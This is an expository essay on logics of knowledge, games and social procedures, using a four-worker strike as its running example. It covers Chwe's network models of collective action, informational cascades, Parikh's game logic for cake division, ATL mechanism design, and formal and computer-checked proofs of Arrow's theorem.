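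For a group, Naumov and Tao use *distributed knowledge*, which is what the members would know if they pooled everything. If only Ann has seen the order book, the three workers count as knowing how to hurt management, even though Ben and Cara don't know what is in it. The know-how operator therefore describes what a group could do after a frank conversation. It also has the same problem with inevitable events as coalition logic, since by one of its laws anyone who knows that the sun is bound to rise knows how to make it rise.

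Know-how also does not settle which of several good plans to follow. The friends who want to meet at one of two cafés know how to do it, since "both go to the first" is certain to work. But "both go to the second" is also certain to work, so they may still end up in different cafés.

### Believing that others are rational

Epistemic game theorists use people's beliefs about one another to try to predict which plans they will choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a player as rational at a world if no other action would give that player a higher expected payoff, given the probabilities the player assigns at that world to the others' actions.

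Suppose Ann is in a dispute with her manager, and the payoffs are as follows, with Ann's first.

| | Manager offers a raise | Manager holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ann strikes alone | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ann works to rule | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Ann works normally | 3, 1 | 0, 3 |

Striking alone is *strictly dominated*, which means that another strategy is better for Ann whatever the manager does. Working to rule is better by one point in both columns. If Ann is rational, she won't strike. The manager would offer a raise only to end a strike, so a rational manager who believes that Ann is rational holds firm. If Ann is rational and believes both that the manager is rational and that the manager believes Ann is rational, she works to rule.

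Players have *common belief in rationality* if everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Each further level of belief justifies one more round of deleting dominated strategies. The handbook chapter *Epistemic game theory* cites as a well-known result that the strategies rational players with this common belief might choose are exactly those that survive *iterated deletion of dominated strategies*.

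In many games, no option is dominated, so none is deleted. In the strike, walking out and staying are each the better choice in some cases, so neither is dominated. All sixteen combinations are compatible with rationality and common belief in it, including one in which Ann and Ben walk out in vain, each having wrongly expected more people to join. In the encyclopedia's example, two players get 3 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. In one of the worlds it describes, both players are rational but choose differently. Ann chose the first option because she thought Bob equally likely to choose either, and Bob had his own reasons for choosing the second. Something besides rationality has to align people's expectations, and the economist Herbert Gintis gives that role to social norms.

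### From games to play

To model a truthful *public announcement* of φ, a logician deletes every world at which φ is false. The deletion procedure for games can be described as a series of such announcements. If the six cells of Ann's dispute are the worlds, announcing "nobody is choosing a dominated action" removes the two in which Ann strikes. Offering a raise becomes dominated in the smaller model, so repeating the announcement removes two more worlds, and a third announcement leaves only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes many of game theory's solution concepts as procedures of deliberation that players carry out before the game begins.

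The logician Johan van Benthem wants to extend this treatment to everything else that players do. The abstract of his *Logic in Play* (2017) advocates "a move from game theory to a theory of play". Game theory describes the rules, payoffs and stable outcomes of a game. A theory of play would also describe how players take in information, revise their beliefs and change their goals during the game.

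One of the encyclopedia's examples shows why this might matter. Player A can end the game at once, which gives him 1, or hand the move to E. E's best action would then leave A with 0, although another action would make both of them better off than if A had ended the game. A foresees this and ends the game. If he hands over the move instead, E has to conclude that he made a mistake, trusts her, or has not thought ahead. If the game had further rounds, her best choice would depend on which of these she believed, and she could not work that out from the rules and payoffs.

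The same applies to Ylikoski's feedback arrow. This month's walkout changes the workers' options, and the workers also learn something about one another from it. A model of play can represent both.

### The square and the kite

A public announcement reaches everybody, but workers often learn from a few friends which coworkers are willing to strike. Chwe's best-known model is about communication between friends, and it fits the four workers exactly.

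Suppose each worker's threshold is a whole number from 1 to 5. Someone with a threshold of 1 would strike alone, and someone with a threshold of 5 would never strike, because there are only four workers. A world is a list of four thresholds in the order Ann, Ben, Cara, Dan, so there are 5⁴ = 625 worlds, and the actual one is 3333. Each worker has told their threshold to the workers they are linked to, and everyone knows who is linked to whom. A worker strikes only if they are certain that enough others will.

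```
     SQUARE                 KITE

  Ann ───── Ben        Ann ───── Ben
   │         │            \     /
   │         │             \   /
  Dan ───── Cara            Cara ───── Dan
```

In the square, Ann knows that Ben and Dan have thresholds of three. That makes three willing people, enough to stop the line. She has not heard from Cara, so she cannot rule out any of the worlds 3313, 3323, 3333, 3343 and 3353. In the last of these, Cara would never strike.

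- At 3353, Ben knows Ann's threshold and Cara's but not Dan's, so he cannot rule out 3355. There, neither Cara nor Dan would ever strike, and at most two workers would be out. Ben therefore stays.
- Dan, who has not heard from Ben, cannot rule out 3553 and stays for the same reason.
- So if Ann walked out at 3353, she would be alone.

Since Ann cannot rule out 3353, she stays at 3333 as well. The other three are in the same position, so the line keeps running. Everybody knows that at least three workers are willing, but Ann does not know that Ben knows it.

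In the kite, Ann, Ben and Cara have all heard from one another. Ann and Ben cannot tell apart the five worlds from 3331 to 3335, while Cara also knows Dan's threshold. In any of these worlds, none of the three considers a world outside the five possible, so it is common knowledge among them that all three have thresholds of three. Each can therefore count on the other two and safely strike, whatever Dan does. Dan has heard only from Cara. He stays in because he cannot rule out 5533, in which Cara would also stay in.

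The two networks have the same number of links, and Ann and Ben each have two friends in both. Coalition logic cannot distinguish them, because the game form is the same and any three workers can stop the line in either. The know-how operator cannot distinguish them either, since Ann, Ben and Cara know in both cases that walking out together would stop the line. Formulas about what the workers know of one another can. Ann knows Cara's threshold in the kite but not in the square, and Ann, Ben and Cara have common knowledge that all three are willing only in the kite.

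Ruan and Thielscher, in *A Logic for Knowledge Flow in Social Networks*, provide such formulas. Their language adds operators for following and unfollowing somebody, and for posting a message that only one's followers receive. After all four workers have posted their thresholds, the formula for common knowledge among Ann, Ben and Cara is true in the kite and false in the square. They also prove that if two people each know a plain fact, it makes no difference who posts it first. The order can matter for messages about knowledge. For example, "Cara doesn't know that Ann is willing" may be true before Ann posts and false afterwards, and nobody can then truthfully post it.

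The formulas describe who knows what. Ruan and Thielscher add the final step, from common knowledge to walking out, in prose, but walking out does not follow automatically. In the kite, it would also be stable for everyone to stay, because nobody in the model has a reason to move first. Common knowledge makes the strike safe, but a further assumption is needed to conclude that it happens. According to lecture slides on Chwe (1999), *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, Chwe assumes that people reach the stable outcome with the most participation.

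The result also depends heavily on workers demanding certainty before they strike. Suppose that each worker either has a threshold of three or would never strike, and that everyone gives a person they have not heard from a 90 per cent chance of being willing. Suppose also that workers in the square walk out if they and both their neighbours are willing. Ann knows that Ben and Dan are willing, but she has not heard from Cara. If Cara is willing, all four walk out, and if she isn't, Ben and Dan stay in and Ann walks out alone. Ann therefore has a 90 per cent chance of joining a full walkout and a 10 per cent chance of standing outside alone. If everyone accepts that risk but no greater one, the whole square strikes. The whole kite can strike too, so the difference between the two networks disappears. In the kite, Dan and Cara need only one more person, and the chance that Ann or Ben is willing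 is 99 per cent. If only one of them is, that person has a 90 per cent chance that Dan is willing, and accepts the risk.

If people must be certain of one another before they act, collective action in larger networks can occur only in *cliques*, where everyone is linked to everyone else. *Relaxing Common Belief for Social Networks* (2020) argues that this condition is unlikely to hold in many of the sparse networks used to model social life. Instead of certainty, it proposes common belief within a faction, where people are only confident of one another.

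In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) thinks that cliques explain why close friends can matter more than acquaintances in recruitment, even though acquaintances spread news more widely because their friends are less likely to know one another. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi, were more likely to take part if they had a close tie to another potential volunteer, while weaker ties made no difference. McAdam thought this was because close friends have more influence. Chwe replies that close ties could work better even if they carried only information, because people whose friends know each other also know what their friends know.

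The data are not enough to decide between them. When McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen controlled for membership of organisations, the effect of close ties disappeared. Chwe suggests that ties and membership may both indicate that someone belongs to a group in which willingness is common knowledge. To test this, he proposes that surveys of protesters, which usually ask whether their friends took part, also ask whether those friends knew one another.

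### Conventions and rituals

The two friends with two cafés could solve their problem by always going to the same one. Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) is about solutions of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits it with the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge. In Lewis's basic definition, a regularity in people's behaviour in some recurring situation is a *convention* if three conditions hold and are common knowledge:

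1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone prefers to conform if the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it.

Lewis later weakened "everyone" to "almost everyone". He also required that some other regularity would have worked instead, so driving on the right is a convention but eating is not.

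The definition explains how a practice can last without agreement or enforcement. People who expect others to conform do best to conform themselves, which gives everyone reason to expect conformity again. A story can also serve as a precedent, whether or not it is true. In a passage Chwe quotes, Lewis imagines telling somebody about two people who lost each other on the subway and met again at Charles Street. If the teller and the listener are later separated the same way, both may go to Charles Street.

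Chwe's account of rituals starts from the same kind of problem. Many people will support a ruler or a protest only if others do, so they need to know what others know. Chwe argues that ceremonies and rallies give them this knowledge, in addition to conveying any message. Someone who hears a repeated phrase realises that other listeners have probably heard it too, and dancers can see that everyone is paying attention, because anyone who wasn't would break the pattern.

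His explanation of inward-facing circles has a small formal model. Two people are on a bus, and each may be awake or asleep. A friend on the pavement invites them for a drink, and each hears the invitation only if awake. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If they face each other and both are awake, that fact is common knowledge, and there are two stable outcomes, one in which they get off and one in which they stay on. If one of them faces away, that person cannot tell whether the other is awake and so stays on. The other can see that the first is facing away and stays on too. The only stable outcome is that both miss the drink, even when both heard the invitation.

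Chwe's evidence comes partly from television. Some goods, such as films, are more attractive when other people choose them too, and viewers of a popular programme know that many others are watching. He found that advertisers paid more per viewer on popular programmes, and that the companies paying this premium tended to sell such goods. The finding fits the theory, though a company might also pay more for viewers it could not reach elsewhere.

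A rival explanation of ritual is that the physical presence of a crowd stirs people's emotions. Chwe grants that it can, but points out that people who sing a national anthem alone at home can feel united with others they know are singing it too. His discussion of meaning shows a limit of epistemic models. In 1976 a proposal for a federal Islamic court of appeal threatened Nigeria with religious conflict. According to the political scientist David Laitin, the Yoruba, who were evenly divided between Christians and Muslims, took moderate positions because they thought of politics in terms of ancestral cities. As Chwe reads the case, Yoruba Christians felt unthreatened because they knew that Yoruba Muslims would not hear the proposal as a call to arms. An epistemic model can represent this knowledge but cannot derive it from the proposal, which other Nigerians interpreted quite differently.

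### False beliefs and informational cascades

In the square, nobody believes anything false. The workers are merely unsure. In *pluralistic ignorance*, people privately reject a norm but believe that others accept it. Suppose that none of the workers approves of unpaid overtime and each thinks that the other three do. With aᵢ for "person i accepts the norm" and Bᵢ for "person i believes", the definition is:

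⋀ᵢ (¬aᵢ ∧ ⋀ⱼ≠ᵢ Bᵢaⱼ)

No person i accepts the norm, but each i believes that every other person j does. If we replaced belief (B) with knowledge (K), the formula could never be true, because people can only know what is true, and nobody accepts the norm.

It follows from the definition that nobody in this position can consistently believe the formula, since Ann would have to believe both that Ben rejects the norm and that she thinks he accepts it. It also follows that a credible public announcement of the formula makes it false, because once all four workers have heard that nobody approves of the overtime, no one believes that the others do. Publishing an anonymous survey might therefore end a practice that nobody likes.

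The formula describes a situation without explaining how people get into it. A natural explanation is that Ann stays late because she thinks the others approve, and they take her staying late as a sign that she approves. To represent this, a modeller has to add a rule by which people infer approval from behaviour, and whether people do infer it that way is an empirical question.

An *informational cascade* begins when the actions of earlier participants make it rational for others to do the same, whatever their own private information indicates. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch introduced the term in 1992. In a standard example, an urn is equally likely to contain two-thirds white balls or two-thirds black balls. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and announce which kind of urn they think it is. If their evidence is evenly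 balanced, they go by their own draw.

The first person announces the colour they drew. So does the second, whose draw either agrees with the first announcement or balances it. Suppose both announce "white" and the third person draws black. Given two white draws and one black, the urn is twice as likely to be white as black, so the third person also announces "white", just as they would have after drawing white. The third announcement therefore gives the fourth person no new evidence, and everyone from then on announces "white".

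The first two draws are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both correct with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the process starts again. The eventual cascade is therefore wrong with probability (1/9) ÷ (5/9), or 1/5. If a hundred people shared their draws, they would almost never be wrong. The logicians Alexandru Baltag, Zoé Christoff, Jens Ulrik Hansen and Sonja Smets formalised this reasoning in 2013 and found that unlimited reasoning about other people's minds does not prevent cascades, even if everyone is aware that cascades occur.

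Wrong cascades are easy to break. If somebody shows the whole group one black ball during a "white" cascade, the next person to draw black has balanced evidence and announces "black". Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published a laboratory version of the urn game in 1997. A cascade formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier announcements had made one possible, so some people followed their own draw when the theory predicted they would ignore it.

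Logicians and sociologists also use threshold models to study how practices spread through large networks. Unlike in cascades, adopters in these models need not learn anything from one another.

### Ideal reasoners and real ones

The knowledge operator comes with an assumption that philosophers call *logical omniscience*. Anything that follows from what a person knows is true at every world the person considers possible, so the person knows it too. People therefore know every logical truth. By Zermelo's theorem, either one player in chess has a winning strategy or both can force a draw. A logically omniscient person who knew the rules would know which is true.

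Some logicians reply that K describes the information available to people, not what they have worked out. Others have changed the logic. In 1988 the computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed that people know something explicitly only if they also have it in mind, which requires a list of the statements each person is aware of. *Resource-bounded* logics limit each person's memory or number of inference steps, so that Ann could reach a conclusion in five steps but not in four. Both approaches avoid omniscience, but the modeller has to find out from outside the logic what people are aware of or how many steps they take.

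Common knowledge involves infinitely many levels of knowledge about knowledge, which nobody can think through. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people track a few levels and otherwise rely on a sense that an event is public. In their first experiment, sixty participants read three stories about Edward and Sally, who both knew of an event such as a car crash. In one story, they saw it together. In another, only one of them knew that the other knew. In the third, each knew that the other knew, but neither had openly acknowledged it. The participants then rated how certain Edward was of statements with zero, two, four and six levels of knowledge about knowledge.

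After public events, the rating was 87.7 per cent for the event itself and fell only slightly with depth, from 76.2 per cent at two levels to 72.5 per cent at six. The experimenters also showed participants a sentence with 18 levels and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it, even if it was hard to follow. After public events, 63.3 per cent agreed, against 23.3 per cent when the knowledge ran only one way. In a second experiment, which used animated videos and 57 participants, 89.5 per cent agreed after a public event, compared with 17.5 per cent when each character had seen the event privately.

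So most people seem to treat a public event as grounds for any number of levels of nested belief. In the second experiment, participants also gave ratings of 30 to 36 per cent to nested beliefs that the characters had no grounds for. Two of the three researchers had made a similar mistake when designing the study, and the third noticed it. The experiments tested judgements about fictional characters, though, not what people do when something is at stake. The researchers also point out that public events can coordinate behaviour without any thought about other minds, as when coral polyps release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon.

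Chwe gives a similar reply to critics of common knowledge. People learn from experience that some situations, such as eye contact, make things mutually obvious, so they need not work through the levels each time. In unfamiliar settings the habit misleads them. At a Xerox research laboratory where cameras and monitors linked the offices, a psychologist was changing her clothes while a male colleague did the same. He had covered his lens, so she couldn't see him and assumed he couldn't see her, but her camera was still on.

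Experiments published by the economist Rosemarie Nagel in 1995 give more direct evidence on how far people reason in games. Each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a target of two-thirds of the average won a prize. Since the average cannot exceed 100, the target cannot exceed 67. If nobody chooses a number above 67, the target cannot exceed 45, and so on down to zero. When the players first tried the game, the average choice was about 37.

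*Level-k models* describe such behaviour. Level-0 players follow some simple rule, such as choosing at random, which gives an average of 50. Level-1 players respond best to level 0 and choose about 33, level-2 players respond best to level 1 and choose about 22, and so on. Many of Nagel's players chose numbers near 33 or 22. But the theory does not specify the rule at level 0 or the share of players at each level, so researchers have to estimate them, and the estimates may not carry over to another game.

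Shallow reasoning can also help a group. Chwe mentions an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two people have ninety-nine levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge but cannot coordinate because they lack the hundredth. People who reason only three levels deep would not notice the missing level, so they could coordinate.

The same can happen in the square. Suppose level-0 workers walk out whenever they are willing to strike in a group of three. A level-1 Ann expects Ben and Dan to do this, counts three people including herself, and walks out. If all four workers are at level 1, all four walk out and the line stops. A level-2 Ann reasons that Cara may be unwilling, in which case Ben and Dan would both hold back. If all four are at level 2, nobody walks out. If one were at level 1 and the other three at level 2, the level-1 worker would walk out alone.

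## Logics of voting and other social procedures

The four workers could avoid this guesswork by holding a ballot and agreeing to act on the result. People design ballots and other procedures for a purpose, so we can ask whether a given procedure achieves it. Programmers ask the same about software, and sometimes they can prove the answer. In *Social software* (2002), the logician Rohit Parikh proposed that logicians construct and verify social procedures as systematically as computer scientists do programs, although he expected complications that don't arise with computers.

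A common way to prove that a program works is to find an *invariant*, a fact that stays true each time the program repeats a loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Approaches to Social Procedures* gives the example of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. The method repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. For example, 20 and 12 become 8 and 12, then 8 and 4, then 4 and 4. Subtracting never changes which numbers divide both, so 4 is also the greatest common divisor of 20 and 12.

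### Game logic

A social procedure involves several people, each of whom chooses their own moves. In *The Logic of Games and its Applications* (2003), Parikh therefore replaces the programs in logics of programs with games. The formula (α)A means that player I has a strategy in the game α that makes A true when the game ends, whatever player II does. Player I also succeeds if the game never ends and player II is responsible.

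Coalition logic describes what people can achieve at each state, but it has no names for the procedures that give them this power. Game logic names them and builds long games out of short ones:

- α; β means playing α and then β.
- α ∨ β means that player I chooses which of the two to play.
- α* means playing α again and again until player I decides to stop.
- αᵈ means playing α with the two players' roles exchanged.

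Game logic lets one break a claim about a long procedure into claims about its steps. For example, (α; β)A is equivalent to (α)(β)A, which means that player I can secure A by playing α and then β exactly when she can use α to reach a position from which she can secure A in β.

Parikh took his axioms from a standard logic of programs but dropped the axiom that if some run of a program can make "A or B" true, then some run can make A true or some run can make B true. This axiom fails when another player also moves. If Ann cuts a cake in two and Ben picks a piece, Ann can be sure of getting the left piece or the right piece, but she can't be sure of getting either one in particular. Parikh proved his axioms complete for games without role exchange and conjectured that one more axiom would be enough for the whole language. *Determined game logic is complete* proves this conjecture.

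With more than two players, (α, i)A means that person i has a strategy in α that secures A against all the others.

### Sharing a cake among three people

The Banach-Knaster procedure extends "I cut, you choose" to larger groups. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara share a cake and like its toppings to different degrees. Ann cuts a piece. Ben and then Cara inspect it, and anyone who thinks it too large may trim it and put the trimmings back with the rest. The last person to trim the piece takes it, or Ann does if nobody trimmed it. The other two then share what is left.

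Parikh counts the procedure as correct if each person has a strategy that guarantees a fair share, meaning a piece they value at a third of the cake or more. Under this strategy, the person cutting cuts a piece they value at exactly a third. A person inspecting a piece trims it to exactly a third by their own valuation if they think it is worth more, and otherwise passes.

Suppose Ann cuts such a piece, and Ben thinks it is worth 40 per cent of the cake. He trims it until he values it at a third. Cara values the trimmed piece at 30 per cent and passes, so Ben takes it. The rest is worth 70 per cent of the cake to Cara, and more than two-thirds to Ann, who valued the piece at a third before Ben trimmed it. One of them cuts the rest into halves, the other chooses, and each gets at least a third.

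To prove that this always works, Parikh uses the statement F(m, k), which means that the main part of the cake, m, is big enough for k people. Let c be the action of cutting a piece x, and r the action of trimming it. Parikh's invariant is

F(m, k) → [r*]F(m, k)

The square brackets mean "however people do this", and the star means "any number of times". Trimming only ever adds to the main part, so if it was big enough for k people before, it still is. Cutting is different:

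F(m, k) → ⟨c⟩(F(m, k − 1) ∧ F(x))

The angle brackets mean only that some cut leaves enough for k − 1 people and makes x a fair share, so a person who cuts carelessly can end up without a fair share.

At the start, F(m, 3) is true for everyone. F(m, 2) is true for Ann as soon as she has cut, and by the invariant it stays true. If Ben got the piece, he was the last to trim it and left it at exactly a third. If he didn't, the piece was worth at most a third to him when he passed or finished trimming, and later trimming can only have made it smaller, so F(m, 2) is true in his estimation. Whoever remains for the second round therefore starts with enough cake for two.

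Parikh calls the proof semi-formal. The University of Amsterdam's *Problem Set 3* (2006) asks students what it would need to be completely formal. One gap is that F has no label showing whose judgement it expresses, although the argument depends on people judging differently. The statements about cutting are also assumptions about cakes that no logic supplies, and they are false of a house that three heirs want to live in.

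The procedure also depends on everyone wanting more cake. Parikh notes that polite adults often try to take less than their share, so for them one would have to reverse the procedure, letting each inspector enlarge the piece and giving it to the last one who does.

Even when people are greedy, a division that meets the definition of fairness may look unfair. In Parikh's example, a dessert is half cake and half icing. Ben likes both equally, but Ann gets 90 per cent of her enjoyment from the icing. If she knows his tastes, she can cut the dessert so that one piece has all the cake and a tenth of the icing. Ben takes that piece, which is worth 55 per cent of the whole to him, and Ann gets a piece worth 81 per cent to her. Each gets more than half by their own tastes, so the division counts as fair, but Parikh compares it to gerrymandering. If neither knew the other's tastes, it would be better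 to choose than to cut.

People can disagree about what counts as fair. The encyclopedia retells a story in which Ram has three flat loaves and Shyam has five. They share them equally with a traveller, who pays them eight gold coins. Ram suggests four coins each, and Shyam thinks he should get five. A wise man gives Shyam seven, because each of the three ate 8/3 loaves, so Ram gave away a third of a loaf and Shyam seven-thirds. A logician can check whether a procedure fits any of these ideas of fairness, but the check does not show which idea is right.

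### Designing a procedure

Parikh's proof concerned an existing procedure. In 2003 Pauly and Michael Wooldridge published a manifesto for using logic to design new ones, a task that economists call mechanism design. They proposed describing a procedure as a model and its purpose as formulas of a strategic logic such as ATL, so that a model checker can test whether the model satisfies the formulas. According to Maubert et al. (2021), people usually verify such designs by hand, which can be very difficult and slow for complex ones.

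Suppose the four workers want a strike ballot with three properties. A decision must come sooner or later whatever anyone does, any three workers must be able to secure a strike call, and nobody may be able to secure one alone. In ATL these become:

- ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ eventually *decided*
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ eventually *strike*, for every group C of three
- ¬⟨⟨i⟩⟩ eventually *strike*, for every worker i

In their first draft, Dan chairs a weekly meeting at which he either adjourns or holds a vote, and three votes are enough for a strike. This draft fails the check because Dan can adjourn forever, so there may never be a decision, and Ann, Ben and Cara cannot secure a strike without him. If the workers let him adjourn only twice, all three formulas are true.

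ATL expresses what people can do, but some procedures work only because of what people want. When two women claimed the same child, King Solomon threatened to cut it in half, and the true mother revealed herself by giving up her claim. This would not work again, because both women would give up their claims. The encyclopedia describes a repeatable version. Solomon asks each woman in turn whether she gives up the child. If neither does, he takes it and offers to sell it back. Each woman writes down a bid. One of them, chosen at random, buys the child for the average of the two bids, and the other pays a small fine. Both women know who the mother is and that she will bid much more, so the other woman can expect only to pay more than the child is worth to her or to pay the fine and get nothing. If she is rational, she gives up the child when Solomon asks.

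*Logic for Automated Mechanism Design* (Wooldridge et al., 2007) surveys extensions of ATL for preferences and for incomplete information. *Programming and Verifying Subgame-Perfect Mechanisms* (Pauly, 2018) instead develops a programming language for auctions, votes and negotiations, with rules for proving them correct. It counts a procedure as correct if a suitable *subgame-perfect equilibrium* exists, that is, a set of strategies from which nobody would gain by departing at any point in the game. This guarantee is weaker than the one for the cake, which protects Ann even if Ben and Cara behave foolishly, because an equilibrium protects her only if the others follow their equilibrium strategies. There may also be more than one equilibrium, as there is in the strike.

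### Arrow's conditions in a formal language

Suppose the workers must rank three demands, pay, hours and safety. A *profile* lists each person's ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn every possible profile into a single ranking for the group. Grandi and Endriss (2012), in *First-Order Logic Formalisation of Impossibility Theorems in Preference Aggregation*, state his conditions as follows:

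- Unanimity: if everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x and y depends only on how each person ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose ranking is always the group's ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all three if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of people.

Majority voting and the Borda rule fail in different ways. Suppose Ann ranks pay first, then hours, then safety; Ben ranks hours, safety, pay; and Cara ranks safety, pay, hours. Two of the three prefer pay to hours, two prefer hours to safety, and two prefer safety to pay, so majority voting on each pair produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda rule, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, always produces a ranking (once there is a way to break ties) but violates independence. If Ann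 and Ben rank pay, safety, hours, while Cara and Dan rank hours, pay, safety, then pay beats hours by six points to four. If Ann and Ben then move safety down to last place, and Cara and Dan move it up to second, hours beats pay by six to four, although nobody has changed their mind about pay and hours.

First-order logic, the standard logic of "for every" and "there is", can quantify over objects but not over rankings. Grandi and Endriss get round this by treating each profile as an object, which they call a *situation*, an idea they took from the computer scientists Tang and Lin. If p(z, x, y, u) means that person z ranks x above y in situation u, and w(x, y, u) means that the group does, Arrow's conditions become:

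- ∀z p(z, x, y, u) → w(x, y, u)
- ∀z (p(z, x, y, u) ↔ p(z, x, y, v)) → (w(x, y, u) ↔ w(x, y, v))
- ∀z ∃x ∃y ∃u (p(z, x, y, u) ∧ w(y, x, u))

The formulas are short, but Arrow's rule has to work for every profile, and four people ranking three demands can produce 6⁴ = 1,296 of them. Grandi and Endriss need a long axiom to ensure that for each situation there is another that differs only in that one person has swapped two alternatives. Repeated swaps produce every ranking of a finite list but not of an infinite one, and Grandi and Endriss prove that, in general, no first-order axioms capture the requirement that the rule work for every profile.

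The other difficulty comes from the assumption that the group is finite. Call a coalition *winning* if the group adopts its ranking of two alternatives whenever its members agree on them. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann proved in 1972 that, given unanimity and independence, the members common to any two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition, and that for every coalition, either it or everybody outside it is winning, but not both. In a finite group, the people who belong to every winning coalition therefore form a winning coalition. It can't include two people, say Ann and Ben, because either Ann is winning alone, which excludes Ben, or everybody except Ann is winning, which excludes her. So it has only one member, who is a dictator. In an infinite society, there may be nobody who belongs to every winning coalition, and so no dictator.

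No first-order formula is true in exactly the finite models, so Grandi and Endriss cannot derive a contradiction from the three conditions alone. They have to add an axiom that fixes the number of people, which gives one proof for four workers and another for five, but no single proof for every finite number.

In *Proving Classical Theorems of Social Choice Theory in Modal Logic*, Ciná and Endriss treat each combination of ballots as a possible world and consider voting rules that pick a single winner. Their formula ◇_C φ means that coalition C could make φ true by changing its ballots while all other ballots stay the same, which is easier than forcing φ whatever the others do. They derive Arrow's theorem inside the logic, along with Amartya Sen's result that unanimity conflicts with giving two people the final say on one private matter each. But the language has separate symbols for each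 voter and each alternative, so a formula about four workers does not apply to five. It also represents only the preferences declared on ballots, so it cannot express the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules under which nobody gains by voting insincerely. A fuller version of the logic adds true preferences.

### Computer-checked proofs

Arrow's original proof of his impossibility theorem contained an error, which Julian Blau pointed out in 1957 and Arrow corrected in the second edition of his book. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) also criticizes later proofs for missing details and incomplete case distinctions, and gives versions that the proof assistant Isabelle has checked line by line. Freek Wiedijk used the proof assistant Mizar, and Souther (2021), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, announced a proof in Lean that he had written with Benjamin Davidson.

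Tang and Lin proved Arrow's theorem partly by computer. They proved by hand that if the theorem is true for two people and three alternatives, it is true for all larger finite cases. With two people and three alternatives there are 36 profiles, so there are 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸, possible rules. They then used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, to show that none of these rules satisfies Arrow's conditions. Researchers have since used this method to find new results. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) uses a solver to prove a new theorem and Lean to verify that the solver's formula expresses the voting problem correctly.

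*A full formal representation of Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Yamamoto 2026) applies formal logic to the proof itself and allows for kinds of preference that economists usually count as irrational. The largest recent project is *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues 2026), a Lean library built with the help of AI. It has more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas, including Arrow's theorem, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and two cake-sharing procedures. Bei and colleagues found AI tools very effective at routine proof work, but the tools sometimes wrote statements that didn't capture the intended idea. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of fairness, but a person still has to judge whether the definition expresses what was meant.

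### Which voting rules a language can describe

Voting theorists often describe a rule by listing conditions that only it satisfies. Pauly argued in 2008 that whether this can be done depends on the language used to write the conditions. In *The Logic Behind Voting*, Pacuit describes starting with a domain of procedures, picking out a class of them, and asking whether some set of formulas in a given language is true of exactly the procedures in that class.

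Suppose a language has formulas of the form Gφ, "the group accepts φ", but no way to mention the members. Ann believes that the firm can afford a rise (p) and that a strike would win it (q). Ben believes only p, and Cara believes only q. Under majority voting the group accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q", so the formula (Gp ∧ Gq) → G(p ∧ q) can be false. It is always true under a dictator and when acceptance requires consensus. The formula Gp ∨ G¬p is always true under a dictator and for a majority of three, but under consensus the group may accept neither p nor ¬p. Together, the two formulas distinguish the three rules. But because the language cannot refer to individual members, no formula in it can distinguish a dictatorship by Ann from one by Ben, or from an arrangement in which they take turns.

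Pauly also thought that, other things being equal, a condition is better if it can be stated in a less expressive language. *Logics for Social Choice* (Endriss 2011) illustrates this with Arrow's conditions. Unanimity concerns only the ballots people cast, while independence compares them with ballots they might have cast instead, so no single election can show that a voting rule violates independence. This is a reason to examine the condition more closely, but a weak reason to reject it. The principle that it shouldn't matter who cast which ballot also compares actual ballots with possible ones, and few people would give it up because of this.

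### The Stanford Housing Draw

Sociologists can use such results to find out how much of an outcome is due to the rules. If a committee keeps switching its priority between pay, hours and safety, its members need not be confused or quarrelsome, because majority voting can produce such cycles even when each member's preferences are consistent. But a proof about a procedure assumes that people follow it. It does not explain why a group has that procedure or why its members feel bound by it, or show whether they accept or understand it.

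Parikh and Pauly studied a case in which people's acceptance of a procedure did not match their understanding of it. Stanford University used to assign students to residences through an annual lottery called the Draw. Students listed eight houses in order of preference, alone or with a group of friends, and received a number. According to Stanford Magazine's *Explanations and Iterations*, the program tentatively gave everyone their first choice, removed the excess students from overfull houses, moved them to their next choice, and repeated this until no house was too full. This is a variant of a matching procedure that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962.

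As the encyclopedia reports, students had nothing to gain by misstating their order of preference. In a simplified version without groups or special priorities, where the students with the worst numbers have to leave an overfull house, the result is the same as if students had chosen in order of their numbers. A student's list matters only when her turn comes, and an honest list then gets her the best place left. Choosing which eight houses to list could still take some strategy. As Stanford Magazine's *Luck of the Draw* explains, a student with a number between 2,001 and 3,000 who listed only the most popular houses might have found all eight full.

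The algorithm was on the university's website, but most students and administrators did not fully understand it. Even so, most students said they believed it was fair. Its programmer found the Draw "transparently obvious" but admitted he was probably still the world's expert on it.

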